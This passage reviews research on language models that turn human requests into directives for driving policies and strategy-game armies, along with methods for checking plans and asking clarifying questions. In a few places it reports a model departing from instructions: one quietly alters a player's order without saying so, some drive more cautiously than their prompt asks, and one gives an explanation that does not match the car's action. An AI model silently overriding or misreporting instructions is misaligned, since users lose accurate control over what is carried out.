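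It is unclear whether the language model took part in training. According to one passage, the random value is "aligned" with the model's directive during training, but according to another, the directive overwrites it only at run time. If the second is right, the policy trained for 100,000 steps without waiting for a language model, and a designer could replace GPT-4o-mini without retraining. The desired lane would also have stayed fixed during each training episode, although in use the mediator can change it midway. This is probably harmless on a highway, where the car often starts outside the desired lane anyway. On a two-way road, the policy may have had little training on cases where the desired lane changes while the car is in the oncoming lane.

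### Weighing the request against safety

Unlike an override, the request here only changes which actions have the highest expected reward. Suppose the car earns 0.2 for each step in the requested lane, and a crash reduces its total reward by 20 through penalties and lost rewards. Waiting three steps for a gap forgoes 0.6, so changing lanes immediately gives a higher expected reward only if it adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk of a crash. If the car earned 2 per step in the lane, the limit would be 30 points.

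These numbers are invented, because Xu and colleagues do not report their weights. The default highway rewards in Farama's documentation for the simulator deduct 1 for a collision and add up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for driving on the right, but include nothing for a passenger's preference. Whatever weights Xu and colleagues used became fixed when training ended, so the agent makes the same trade-off between the request and the risk for a passenger on the way to hospital as for one who would like a better view.

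The safety mask acts after the policy has chosen an action. In other systems, "mask" often means a filter that acts before the policy chooses. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mask that removes unsafe lane changes before a PPO agent chooses, and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes this kind of masking from replacing an unsafe action and from projection, which finds the closest safe action.

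The mask's effect depends on whether it acts before or after the policy chooses an action. Suppose the policy would change to the left lane with probability 0.6, cruise with 0.3 and speed up with 0.1, and the left lane is occupied. Filtering out the lane change before the choice raises the probability of cruising to 0.75 and of speeding up to 0.25. If the system instead checks the action after the choice, it rejects that action 60% of the time and needs a replacement, which Xu and colleagues do not specify. They describe the mask as acting at run time. If it also replaced actions during training, it would be an override and could distort learning in the same ways.

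Xu and colleagues list as a contribution an adaptive coordination mechanism that lets the policy delay or override directives for safety. The only components in their description of the method that could do this are the reward and the mask. Their evidence is one episode on the two-way road. Twenty seconds in, the mediator instructed the car to return to the right lane while a faster vehicle was approaching from behind. The car first accelerated to widen the gap and changed lanes three seconds later. The mask may have blocked an immediate lane change, but a check that only accepts or rejects actions would not make the car accelerate. The policy probably accelerated because its training rewarded speed and penalised collisions. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the car delays a directive or never carries it out, and they do not describe any message that would tell the passenger.

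### What happens to "I'm running late"

The paper's opening example of a request is "please speed up, I'm running late". The simulator has an action for going faster, but the directive has no field for speed. The preference term of the reward covers only the car's position across the road. The efficiency term rewards speed whether or not the passenger is in a hurry. The memory bank affects only the language model's next input. Xu and colleagues describe directives as "parameters" and say the system fulfills lane or speed preferences, but the only instruction input they define is lateral position. Adding an input for speed would have had no effect unless training also rewarded the car for matching it.

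The mediator therefore has to express hurry as a choice of lane. This works in the case study, where the passenger is late for work and the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle on a two-way road. The language model finds the oncoming lane clear and requests the left lane after one second, and the car completes the change by the third second and passes. On an empty road, the sensible directive would be to stay in the current lane. The policy would then receive the same numbers as if the passenger were content, so the car would drive exactly as before. A carsick passenger's request for a gentler ride is even harder to convey, because no choice of lane corresponds to driving gently.

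A choice of lane carries two bits of information on a four-lane highway and one on a two-lane road. "Overtake this tractor" and "I'd rather be on the left" become the same directive. A malicious request to hit the car in the left lane could also produce it, unless the language model detects the problem during its reasoning. Even then, the slot must be filled with a lane number, as it apparently has no value for "no request". If the system fills it with the current lane when the passenger is silent, the policy treats that lane as a preference, which favours staying there.

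The directive also has no ending condition. In the case study, the car finished moving into the oncoming lane at 3 seconds and returned at 23 seconds. At the system's average speed on this road, it would have covered about 136 metres there. The mediator sent the instruction to return in a second directive, so a slow or failed reply could have left the preference for the oncoming lane in place. The preference term would then have rewarded the car for staying there, although the policy and the mask might have moved it back.

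The narrow format also limits the effect of the language model's mistakes. If the model misinterprets the passenger's request, it can only output the wrong lane, and the policy can still stay out of that lane. Adding a target speed would be straightforward, by drawing it at random in training and rewarding the car for matching it. But training would then have to cover every combination of lane and speed, which is already 20 with four lanes and five speeds.

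### Directives that carry more

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) gives its simulated car a richer directive. Its mediator, Jev, returns probabilities for predefined answers instead of writing text. When the passenger speaks, Jev estimates whether the request is unsafe, whether it concerns driving, how aggressively the car should drive, and which manoeuvre the passenger wants. The system refuses a request if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.8, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It passes an accepted request to the driving agent both in the passenger's own words and in a standard form. For lane changes and requests to let another car in, it also keeps checking whether the manoeuvre is complete. Once it is, only the driving style still applies.

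The car did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials with 24 different commands. However, Jev chose the car's action at every step, so the experiment shows what a directive can convey but not whether a reinforcement learning policy could learn to use it. Jev's collision rate was 26.0% when it read positions and speeds from a text description, and fell to 2.4% when it received predictions of what each action would lead to. Simple predictions worked nearly as well, with a collision rate of 2.8% when they assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed and heading.

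Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, used reinforcement learning to train one policy for fast driving and another for comfortable driving. Both policies also obey a stop command. GPT-4.1-mini classifies each passenger request as fast, comfort or stop, and it classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. Its one error was dangerous because it classified a request to stop as a request for comfort. To catch such errors, the system repeats its interpretation to the passenger and asks for confirmation before it acts.

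Even a correct directive may not have the effect its name suggests. The fast policy averaged 4.51 m/s and the comfort policy 4.40 m/s, a difference of about ten seconds on a six-minute trip. Traffic lights and other cars presumably limited both speeds. Following distance differed far more: the fast policy stayed 3.0 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and the comfort policy 6.4 seconds. A late passenger would therefore get a less comfortable ride and arrive at almost the same time.

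Braoui and colleagues' system also gives the passenger an explanation when the car does not follow a request. A second language model call checks whether the car's action conflicts with the passenger's wish, and a third writes the explanation. The explanation is a guess, because the language model receives the situation and the action but not the policy's calculations. In one example, the system told the passenger that the car was accelerating to merge with traffic, although the road had one lane in each direction and the described route included no merge.

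*Drive As You Like* (2025) maps a remark such as "I'm going to be late soon" to one of four trained driving strategies, and shows how much these depend on the reward. When the reward for the conservative strategy directly favoured low speed and gentle acceleration, average speed fell from 5.02 to 4.06 during training. With an indirect reward, it fell only to 4.94, so a mediator that correctly picked this strategy would change little. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) avoids this problem by translating the request into settings for a conventional planner instead of using reinforcement learning.

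### Results on three roads

Xu and colleagues tested their system on a four-lane highway, at an on-ramp where the car has to merge, and on a two-way rural road where overtaking means facing oncoming traffic. They ran at least 100 episodes in each setting. They compared it with PPO, DQN (a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network) and DiLu, in which a language model makes the driving decisions. In the table, time to collision is the time two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their speeds, so a higher minimum is safer.

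| Road | System | Average speed (m/s) | Variability of acceleration | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | DiLu | 23.30 | 0.43 | 23.92 |
| Highway | DQN | 24.52 | 6.17 | 7.45 |
| Highway | PPO | 22.47 | 0.41 | 31.88 |
| Highway | Xu and colleagues | 25.46 | 0.38 | 8.65 |
| Merging | DiLu | 15.88 | 2.01 | 7.59 |
| Merging | DQN | 18.69 | 3.72 | 2.62 |
| Merging | PPO | 16.31 | 1.96 | 5.21 |
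| Merging | Xu and colleagues | 14.51 | 0.32 | 18.93 |
| Two-way | DiLu | 7.55 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| Two-way | DQN | 7.83 | 0.48 | 2.93 |
| Two-way | PPO | 5.05 | 0.30 | 10.36 |
| Two-way | Xu and colleagues | 6.80 | 0.19 | 4.54 |

The system drove most smoothly on all three roads. On the highway it was also the fastest. Its safety margin there was smaller than that of PPO or DiLu, but still comfortable. When merging, it was the slowest and kept the largest margin. On the two-way road, DQN and DiLu were faster on average. This is surprising, because in Xu and colleagues' case study of that road, the baselines stay behind the slower vehicle while the system overtakes it. The case study may not be typical.

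The abstract claims a lower collision rate, but neither the text nor the table gives one. Success rates appear only in a bar chart, where the new system scores highest on every road. The paper gives no figures for how often the car did what the passenger asked.

It is also unclear whether the baselines received any request. Xu and colleagues criticise PPO for violating passengers' requests for timely arrival, but they describe no way for PPO or DQN to receive one. DiLu works from text, and they remark that it interprets instructions well, which suggests that it did receive them. The same uncertainty affects the training curves. On the highway, the new system ended with a return 30% higher than that of A2C, another on-policy method. If the reward included a bonus for driving in a randomly chosen lane, and the baselines could not observe which lane it was, they would have been in that lane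 only about a quarter of the time by chance, and a gap would be unsurprising. If they did have the instruction as an input, the gap shows the benefit of a better network. The gap does not measure the language model's contribution in either case. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether the baselines had the safety mask, which might by itself explain a difference in collisions.

A fairer comparison would give PPO the same slot, reward and mask, and could use a simple rule instead of the language model to choose the lane. The method in *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) could measure whether the car follows instructions. It runs the same scene twice, with instructions that are both feasible but exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight. A car that always turns left succeeds in half of the runs but never in both runs of a pair.

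The systems they tested are vision-language-action models, which have no separate mediator. In the main simulator, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart under the other instruction. In a second set of scenes, one model never collided or left the road but completed no pairs. A good driving record is therefore little evidence that a car follows instructions. Xu and colleagues' car might do well on pairs that ask for different lanes. On an empty road, though, it would fail a pair in which one instruction asks it to hurry and the other asks it to take its time, because both would probably put the same number in the slot.

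### The language model's own caution

The mediator may also add its own bias. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the same simulator with two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. No passenger makes a request in the experiment. The paper compared a DQN policy, each language model driving alone, and a combination in which the language model scores the policy's actions during training and the policy then drives without it. In the combination, the language model affects the policy through the reward instead of the inputs, but its bias is relevant to any mediator that has to judge what a good driver would do.

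A run succeeds if the car doesn't collide. The speed score runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. "Highway-fast" is a version of the highway that needs less computation, and all training took place on it. Each cell gives the success rate and the speed score over 100 episodes:

| Road | DQN, 20,000 steps | DQN, 50,000 steps | Qwen alone | Gemma alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63%, 0.83 | 89%, 0.68 | 87%, 0.23 | 91%, 0.07 |
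| Highway-fast | 64%, 0.74 | 79%, 0.64 | 72%, 0.26 | 94%, 0.05 |
| Merging | 62%, 0.77 | 73%, 0.74 | 31%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.14 |

Gemma's 94% on highway-fast came with a speed score of 0.05, near the bottom of the scale. The car drove at about 20.5 m/s (74 km/h) and never changed lanes. Anvar and colleagues point out that slow driving is especially safe in this simulator because the other vehicles pull ahead and leave the car alone on the road. Agents trained with reinforcement learning can learn this too. The DQN policy became slower with more training, and *Drive Like a Human* (2023) describes a learned agent that slowed down at the start of each run to open up space in front of it.

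The language models' caution comes partly from the prompt, which puts safety first and allows them to slow down when unsure, although it also calls for a speed of about 30 m/s when safe. But the prompt doesn't fully explain their caution. In one test case, a collision was one second away in the current lane and four seconds away in the right lane. Both models slowed down, even though the prompt recommends changing lanes in this situation.

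For the combined condition, the language model gave each action a score from 0 to 10, based on the car's speed and the time to collision in its own lane before and after the action. Anvar and colleagues rescaled this to a number s between 0 and 1 and combined it with the simulator's reward R in three ways. They added the two, averaged them, or subtracted 0.5 from s before adding and then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. Each cell gives the success rate, the speed score and the average number of lane changes:

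| Road | Training steps | Model | Added | Averaged | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20,000 | Qwen | 92%, 0.57, 5.01 | 73%, 0.77, 4.57 | 96%, 0.50, 2.61 |
| Highway | 20,000 | Gemma | 95%, 0.23, 1.44 | 100%, 0.35, 1.89 | 94%, 0.48, 4.91 |
| Highway | 50,000 | Qwen | 91%, 0.32, 2.07 | 57%, 0.78, 7.83 | 80%, 0.70, 8.22 |
| Highway | 50,000 | Gemma | 95%, 0.23, 2.45 | 99%, 0.26, 1.15 | 97%, 0.22, 0.68 |
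| Highway-fast | 20,000 | Qwen | 96%, 0.43, 3.26 | 60%, 0.71, 3.37 | 87%, 0.45, 1.85 |
| Highway-fast | 20,000 | Gemma | 93%, 0.23, 1.07 | 98%, 0.26, 1.45 | 91%, 0.42, 3.06 |
| Highway-fast | 50,000 | Qwen | 89%, 0.26, 1.46 | 57%, 0.73, 5.11 | 79%, 0.60, 4.52 |
| Highway-fast | 50,000 | Gemma | 91%, 0.22, 1.55 | 96%, 0.21, 0.71 | 96%, 0.20, 0.57 |
| Merging | 20,000 | Qwen | 67%, 0.68, 1.53 | 46%, 0.81, 1.06 | 72%, 0.55, 0.93 |
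| Merging | 20,000 | Gemma | 93%, 0.23, 1.88 | 91%, 0.34, 1.05 | 84%, 0.44, 1.24 |
| Merging | 50,000 | Qwen | 90%, 0.30, 2.47 | 54%, 0.79, 3.28 | 74%, 0.73, 3.70 |
| Merging | 50,000 | Gemma | 91%, 0.39, 1.77 | 98%, 0.34, 0.69 | 97%, 0.37, 0.62 |

Anvar and colleagues conclude that the way of combining the scores matters. The table doesn't support their other conclusion, that the combined policies consistently fall between the two extremes. With averaged rewards, Qwen's policies crashed more often than plain DQN in five of six comparisons, while Gemma's reached success rates of up to 100%, higher than either DQN or Gemma alone.

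The second claim has a deeper problem, because the three formulas are almost the same. Averaging gives (R + s) / 2, which is half of the added reward, and halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The centred total, R + s − 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2, which again gives (R + s) / 2. If the program followed the description, the agents in the last two columns trained on identical rewards, but Qwen's success rates differ between those columns by up to 27 percentage points. Most of that difference must come from chance in training or in the language model's scores, so a single cell of the table is weak evidence.

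Policies trained with Gemma's scores were slower and had a higher success rate than plain DQN in all 18 comparisons, which is much too consistent to be chance. They learned caution from the language model and remained cautious after it was removed.

A mediator with the same tendency would be a problem for a passenger in a hurry. Xu and colleagues prompt their language model to check its reasoning for safety, the policy has learned to avoid collisions, and the mask then checks the action again. The policy and the mask respond to the traffic at that moment, but caution in the language model changes the request itself. If the model translates a late passenger's request into staying behind the slower vehicle, the policy receives the same number as if the passenger had asked to stay there.

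## A player commanding an army, and how instructions are misread

The passenger's request in the driving system had to fit into a single lane number. Commanding a thousand soldiers takes a much larger directive, which can express more of what the person wants but also leaves more for the language model to get wrong. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) describes HIVE, a system that lets one player command up to 2,000 units in a strategy game by talking to a language model. The units follow hand-written scripts and don't learn, so HIVE provides no evidence about reinforcement learning. It does show how well language models translate an instruction into a plan, because no learned policy can help or interfere.

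### From a sentence to a plan

The player describes a strategy before the battle starts. The language model also receives the rules, a text description of the map, and the position and health of every unit. It then writes a plan made up of numbered steps. Each step contains:

- *prerequisites*, the earlier steps that must finish first;
- an *objective*, either to eliminate certain enemies or to reach certain positions;
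- one or more *unit groups*, each with a list of unit numbers, a target position and a behaviour.

In this game, cavalry beat archers, archers beat spearmen and spearmen beat cavalry. When a prompt asked for a plan that exploits these weaknesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three steps:

| Step | Prerequisite | Objective | Cavalry | Archers | Spearmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Reach positions | Go to the west bridge | Go to the west bridge | Go to the west bridge |
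| 1 | Step 0 | Reach positions | Go to (21, 76), attack archers | Go to (76, 21), attack spearmen | Go to (76, 76), attack cavalry |
| 2 | Step 1 | Eliminate all enemies | Go to (15, 85), attack archers | Go to (85, 15), attack spearmen | Go to (85, 85), attack cavalry |

The game checks the objectives after every time step and activates the next part of the plan when its prerequisites are complete. A unit without a new assignment keeps its old one.

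Each group follows a *behaviour tree*, a kind of decision diagram common in robotics and games. Its end points are conditions, such as whether an enemy is in sight, and actions, such as attacking the closest enemy. Two kinds of node connect them. A *sequence* runs its branches in order until one fails, so it can express "if an enemy is close, move away". A *fallback* runs its branches in order until one succeeds. The tree for long-range attack is a fallback in which an archer backs away from enemies that come too close, otherwise shoots if it can, and otherwise walks towards its target. Each unit runs through its tree at every time step, using only what it can see within 15 metres. HIVE's language model can choose among five such trees and name the enemy types to attack, but it can't write a new tree.

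*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work similarly for StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, but uses two language models. One devises a strategy and the other translates it into game commands, while a script handles the units' reflexes. The system holds each command until the game can carry it out. SwarmBrain won every match against the four easiest computer opponents tested and 76% against the next level, "Hard". No person gives it orders, so these results are about planning. Shao and colleagues use a second language model because a single one struggled to do everything at once, but this adds another translation that can go wrong.

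### What the benchmark measures

Anne and colleagues tested nine language models on five tasks, with ten wordings of the instruction for each. They wrote all the instructions in advance, so no player took part in a live dialogue. HIVE executed each plan once, without asking for corrections. The table shows wins for the three highest-scoring models and for all nine together:

| Test | Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | All nine |
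|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Destroy 1,000 spearmen with 500 spearmen and 500 archers | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 4/90 |
| Exploit weakness | Beat an army of equal size and composition | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 5/90 |
| Follow markers | Get at least one of 300 spearmen past 1,200 enemies, along marked points | 9/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 51/90 |
| Exploit terrain | The same, along a route described in words | 4/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 | 14/90 |
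| Strategize points | Keep 900 spearmen from reaching a camp by guarding nine bridges | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 10/90 |
| Total | | 19/50 | 18/50 | 12/50 | 84/450 |

These scores are from 2024 models. Shortly before publication, Anne and colleagues ran a preliminary test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won 26 of 50. They also conclude that HIVE possesses all five abilities because Claude 3.5 Sonnet won each test at least once, but this is a generous standard, since one win in ten is enough to meet it.

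Whether a plan wins also doesn't show whether it translates the instruction correctly. A plan can follow the instruction exactly and lose because the strategy was poor, or misread it and still win. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that assess separately whether a robot system interprets an instruction correctly and whether the robot carries it out. HIVE's bridge task could easily be assessed in a similar way, by counting the bridges to which the plan sends both archers and spearmen, as the instruction asks. Without such a count, we can't rule out that many of the 31 attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't win were correct translations.

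### How much the wording matters

Anne and colleagues found that changing a single word could lead to a drastically different plan. They alternated between phrases that a commander would not expect to affect the outcome of a battle, such as "make a plan" and "design a plan", or "archers" and "long-range units".

But the ten wordings don't always mean the same thing. In the terrain test, the objective is in the south-west, but six wordings give the army's destination as the "south-east corner". The other four correctly use "left-bottom corner", so the researchers probably confused east and west when they varied the terms for directions. In the coordination test, archers are supposed to stand behind the close-range units in some wordings and stay far from the enemy in others, which could call for a different formation. Some of the variation in the plans may therefore be a reasonable response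 to different instructions.

The bridge task is a better test, because its wordings differ mostly in details such as "guard", "defend" and "protect". Claude 3.5 Sonnet won with three of the ten wordings. This suggests that wording matters, but chance could also be responsible, because each model wrote only one plan per wording. Anne and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero where they could, but note that this doesn't remove all randomness. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark on a new strategy game, gives an example from models running on a local computer, where the same prompt produced a different first choice when another game was using the same graphics processor. To measure the effect of wording, one would have to repeat each wording several times and check whether plans differ more between wordings than between repeats of the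 same wording.

### With and without a human strategy

To find out what the player contributes, Anne and colleagues replaced the player's strategy with a general request to analyse the situation and find a good plan. The models still knew the goal of each scenario. In the terrain test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o won seven of 20 attempts with a human strategy and none without one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Their wins in the coordination test fell from two of 20 to none, which could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its three wins at the bridges, but both models' median performance there fell.

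The comparison shows that a good strategy helps, but not that an ordinary player would supply one, because the people who designed the scenarios also wrote the instructions. They knew, for example, that the enemies could not fight in the forest, and based the route on that.

Anne and colleagues also replaced the text description of the map with an image, either plain or with one of two coordinate aids drawn on it. Performance generally fell. At the bridges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won three times with text, once with the plain image and twice with the better aid. In the terrain test it could not use the plain image, though GPT-4o could. The text lists the coordinates of every bridge, so the model only has to copy them, whereas with an image it has to estimate them.

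Text can also be a poor way to show a model the state of the game. HIVE lists the coordinates of every unit, so 1,600 units take 3,200 numbers. Anne and colleagues attribute the poor results in the weakness test to the models struggling to work out squad positions from such lists. An ordinary program could calculate each squad's average position and give the model those three points instead. When Anne and colleagues raised the number of units, up to 4,000, GPT-4o also returned more empty and invalid plans, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

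### Newer models and larger games

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, tested newer models in Beyond All Reason, a strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The models play without human instructions, so the results show how well they plan rather than how well they follow orders. The game pauses while a model is thinking. In one-against-one matches, the win rates at three levels of computer opponent were:

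| Player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmBrain, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 23% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues' agent, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 43% | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues' agent, with Grok 4.6 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Human, same interface | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap was wider in larger matches. When the model's team had three players against four, or when four players all fought each other, no system won more than 20% of games at any level, while people won at least 70%. The comparison included no Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how the one that led HIVE's ranking would perform.

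The format of the directive mattered a great deal. Kim and colleagues' agent can form groups of units and give each group a series of commands, with conditions for moving from one to the next. Without group control and the features that depend on it, the agent's win rate at level 2 fell from 43% to 7%. An apparent failure to plan may therefore be partly due to the format, and this could also apply to HIVE's scores.

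Removing images from Kim and colleagues' agent lowered its win rate from 43% to 20%. With 30 games in each condition, this is only suggestive evidence that images helped. It doesn't contradict the HIVE result, because Kim and colleagues gave their agent images in addition to text, while Anne and colleagues replaced the map description with images.

### Changing strategy by voice

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets a person direct a StarCraft II army during the game by speaking or typing. A language model suggests a change of strategy, and if the player approves it, the system adjusts a behaviour tree that carries it out. Like HIVE, the system has no learned policy. Players can still use the mouse and keyboard.

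Twelve people played three games with the system and three without it, against a computer opponent at the "Very Hard" level:

| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with it | Instruction following (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 novices | 0% | 42% | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 4 intermediate | 58% | 75% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 experts | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Each percentage is based on only 12 games. Intermediate players won two more games than before, and novices went from no wins to five. Even the novices' gain may have little to do with language, because the behaviour tree can play much of the game by itself. Ma and colleagues did not test the tree without spoken or written commands, so their results don't show how much the commands added.

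The ratings for instruction following are more relevant to translation, although they came from the research team rather than the players. The system followed novices' instructions much better than experts'. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because experts have more complex strategies. A novice who asks for "a sky army" will probably accept any sensible set of flying units, but an expert may have a particular mix and moment of attack in mind, and the behaviour tree may have no settings for them.

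### How an order goes wrong

The simplest failure is *invalid output*. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters could not follow HIVE's plan format and won nothing. Stronger models can still make small formatting errors, and HIVE's prompt includes reminders such as to write "archer" instead of "archers". Invalid output is the easiest failure to catch because a program can check a plan against the format's rules without knowing what the player wanted. HIVE rejects a plan if its grammar is wrong or if it refers to a unit or behaviour that doesn't exist.

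*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses such a check for robot swarms. A language model turns a spoken or written command into a complete behaviour tree, and a parser accepts the tree only if it is well formed and contains only permitted actions and conditions. The parser rejected every tree that Falcon3, a ten-billion-parameter model, wrote without examples in the prompt. After Falcon3 was trained further on 2,063 pairs of commands and trees, the parser accepted 72% of its trees, and 98% when the prompt also included two examples. But the parser does not check whether a tree does what the command meant. For example, one test command is to detect a target and freeze after reaching it. A tree that freezes the robots as soon as they detect the target could still pass, because it could be built entirely from permitted parts.

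*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), a benchmark in which language models play against each other, silently discards illegal actions. This may suit a competition, but a commander who hears nothing will assume that the troops are on their way. It would be better to return the error to the model for another attempt and tell the player if that fails too.

A *wrong reference* is harder to detect. HIVE's bridge map has five bridges over its northern river. If a player says "hold the northern bridge", the model has to choose one of the five, and a plan for any of them is valid. The parser can confirm that a bridge exists at the target, but not that it's the one the player meant.

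The model can also get the priority wrong when an instruction contains two aims. HIVE's coordination prompts combine destroying the enemies as quickly as possible with protecting the archers, but don't specify how much time the army may lose to keep the archers safe. The plan format makes this worse because it has no field for acceptable losses. A player who says "hold the bridges, but don't lose the archers" can get archers who keep their distance, but none of the five behaviour trees, as Anne and colleagues describe them, makes a wounded unit retreat.

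The mistaken "south-east" in the terrain test shows the danger of literal compliance. By that point in the route, the army has crossed west over the map's only bridge, which 1,200 enemies guard. A literal plan would send it back across the bridge to the south-east corner, then over the bridge a third time to reach the objective. Given one of the wordings with this mistake, GPT-4o sent the army to the south-western forest instead, without mentioning the change, and won.

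That correction was also a guess, and a mediator that corrects a player's mistakes without telling them may also change instructions that the player meant. If the player had wanted to return east to lure the guards away, GPT-4o's plan would have been a serious misreading, worded just as confidently.

Other guesses *fill a gap* in the instruction. When a player asked HIVE to protect all the bridges with archers and close-range units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned about 39 of each to every bridge. It also described the camp's centre as a fallback position, which the player had not requested. The equal split was sensible because the enemy also divided its army among the bridges. If most of the enemy had come over one bridge, 78 defenders would have faced hundreds of spearmen there, and the player would not have chosen that distribution. Every instruction leaves such gaps, and a mediator must fill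 some of them to be useful, but it is hard to tell which guesses the player would want to hear about.

### Checking the plan before the battle

Anne and colleagues suggest letting the player review the plan before it runs. Two of the five plans they print come with an offer to make adjustments, but nobody was there to reply in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues' system waits for approval, and Braoui and colleagues' passenger system repeats its interpretation before acting.

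Approval works only if the player sees the actual plan. In HIVE, the language model writes both the plan and the explanation, and the two can differ. Before giving its bridge plan, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted ten bridges, "5 on the Northern River and 4 on the Southern River", but the plan correctly covered nine. In the weakness test, it said the enemy spearmen were in the north-east, although both its explanation and its plan gave coordinates in the south-east. In both cases the explanation contained an error and the plan was right. The reverse could happen just as easily, and a player who saw only the explanation would then approve a bad plan.

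Because the plan has a fixed format, a program could draw it on the map instead, with an arrow from each group to its target. A player would immediately notice an arrow to the wrong bridge. A wrong priority would be harder to see, since an arrow doesn't show what the archers will do when the fighting starts. Reviewing the plan also takes time, which players have before a battle but may not have during one.

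*Map markers* prevent some wrong references instead of catching them later. HIVE's player can click on a point, label it A, and use the label in the instruction. The marker and terrain tests used the same map, armies and objective. Across all nine models, plans won 51 of 90 attempts with markers and 14 of 90 with a route described in words. This is the largest difference in the benchmark, but six of the ten terrain prompts gave incorrect directions, which account for an unknown part of it. Markers require the player to do more of the planning, and they can't express a condition such as "retreat if the cavalry arrive".

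Before each battle, the system could run a *rewording test*, in which it restates the instruction in several ways, generates a plan from each version, and compares where the plans send the troops. If four plans defend the second northern bridge and three defend the third, the system should ask the player which bridge they meant. But agreement between the plans is weak evidence that they are right. If the player wrote "south-east" by mistake, every faithful rewording will repeat the mistake, and the models may all make the same wrong guess about anything the instruction omits. The test also multiplies the waiting time, which was already several seconds per plan with HIVE's models, unless the system can generate the plans in parallel.

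### Asking when unsure

HIVE's prompt encourages the language model to ask the player questions, but the model could not receive answers in the benchmark. A model that can ask questions needs a rule for when to ask, so that it doesn't act on bad guesses or ask so many questions that answering them takes the player as much work as writing the plan.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) derive such a rule in *Robots That Ask For Help* from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's uncertain answer into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. In their main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter.

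These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the system needs a *calibration set*: examples of earlier situations in which someone has recorded the correct option. Suppose the designers of an army game have nine. For each one they calculate a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. In order, the invented scores are:

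0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.51, 0.70, 0.92

The designers also choose an acceptable failure rate ε, here 20%. With N examples, the method takes the score at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. From now on, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

A player orders, "Hold the northern bridge." The model gives a probability of 0.46 to the second bridge, 0.37 to the third, 0.10 to all five, 0.04 to the first and 0.03 to "not listed". Only the second and third bridges reach 0.30, so the system asks which of the two the player means. If the model had given 0.81 to the second bridge, no other option would have reached 0.30, and the system would have sent the troops there without asking.

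The threshold works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the set contains the correct option. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model will produce larger sets and ask for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2, at the same rate of correct plans.

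Nine examples are too few to guarantee a failure rate of 5%. In that case k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the system would have to keep every option. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples. Even then, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, and one unlucky set could give a worse result. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target rate holds with 99% probability for the particular set they drew. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the entire task.

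They compared the method with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their sum reaches a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods would produce correct plans equally often:

| Robot task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | Conformal prediction, target 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
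| Sorting food, several steps | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting food, several steps | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, one step | Conformal prediction, target 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, one step | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, one step | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

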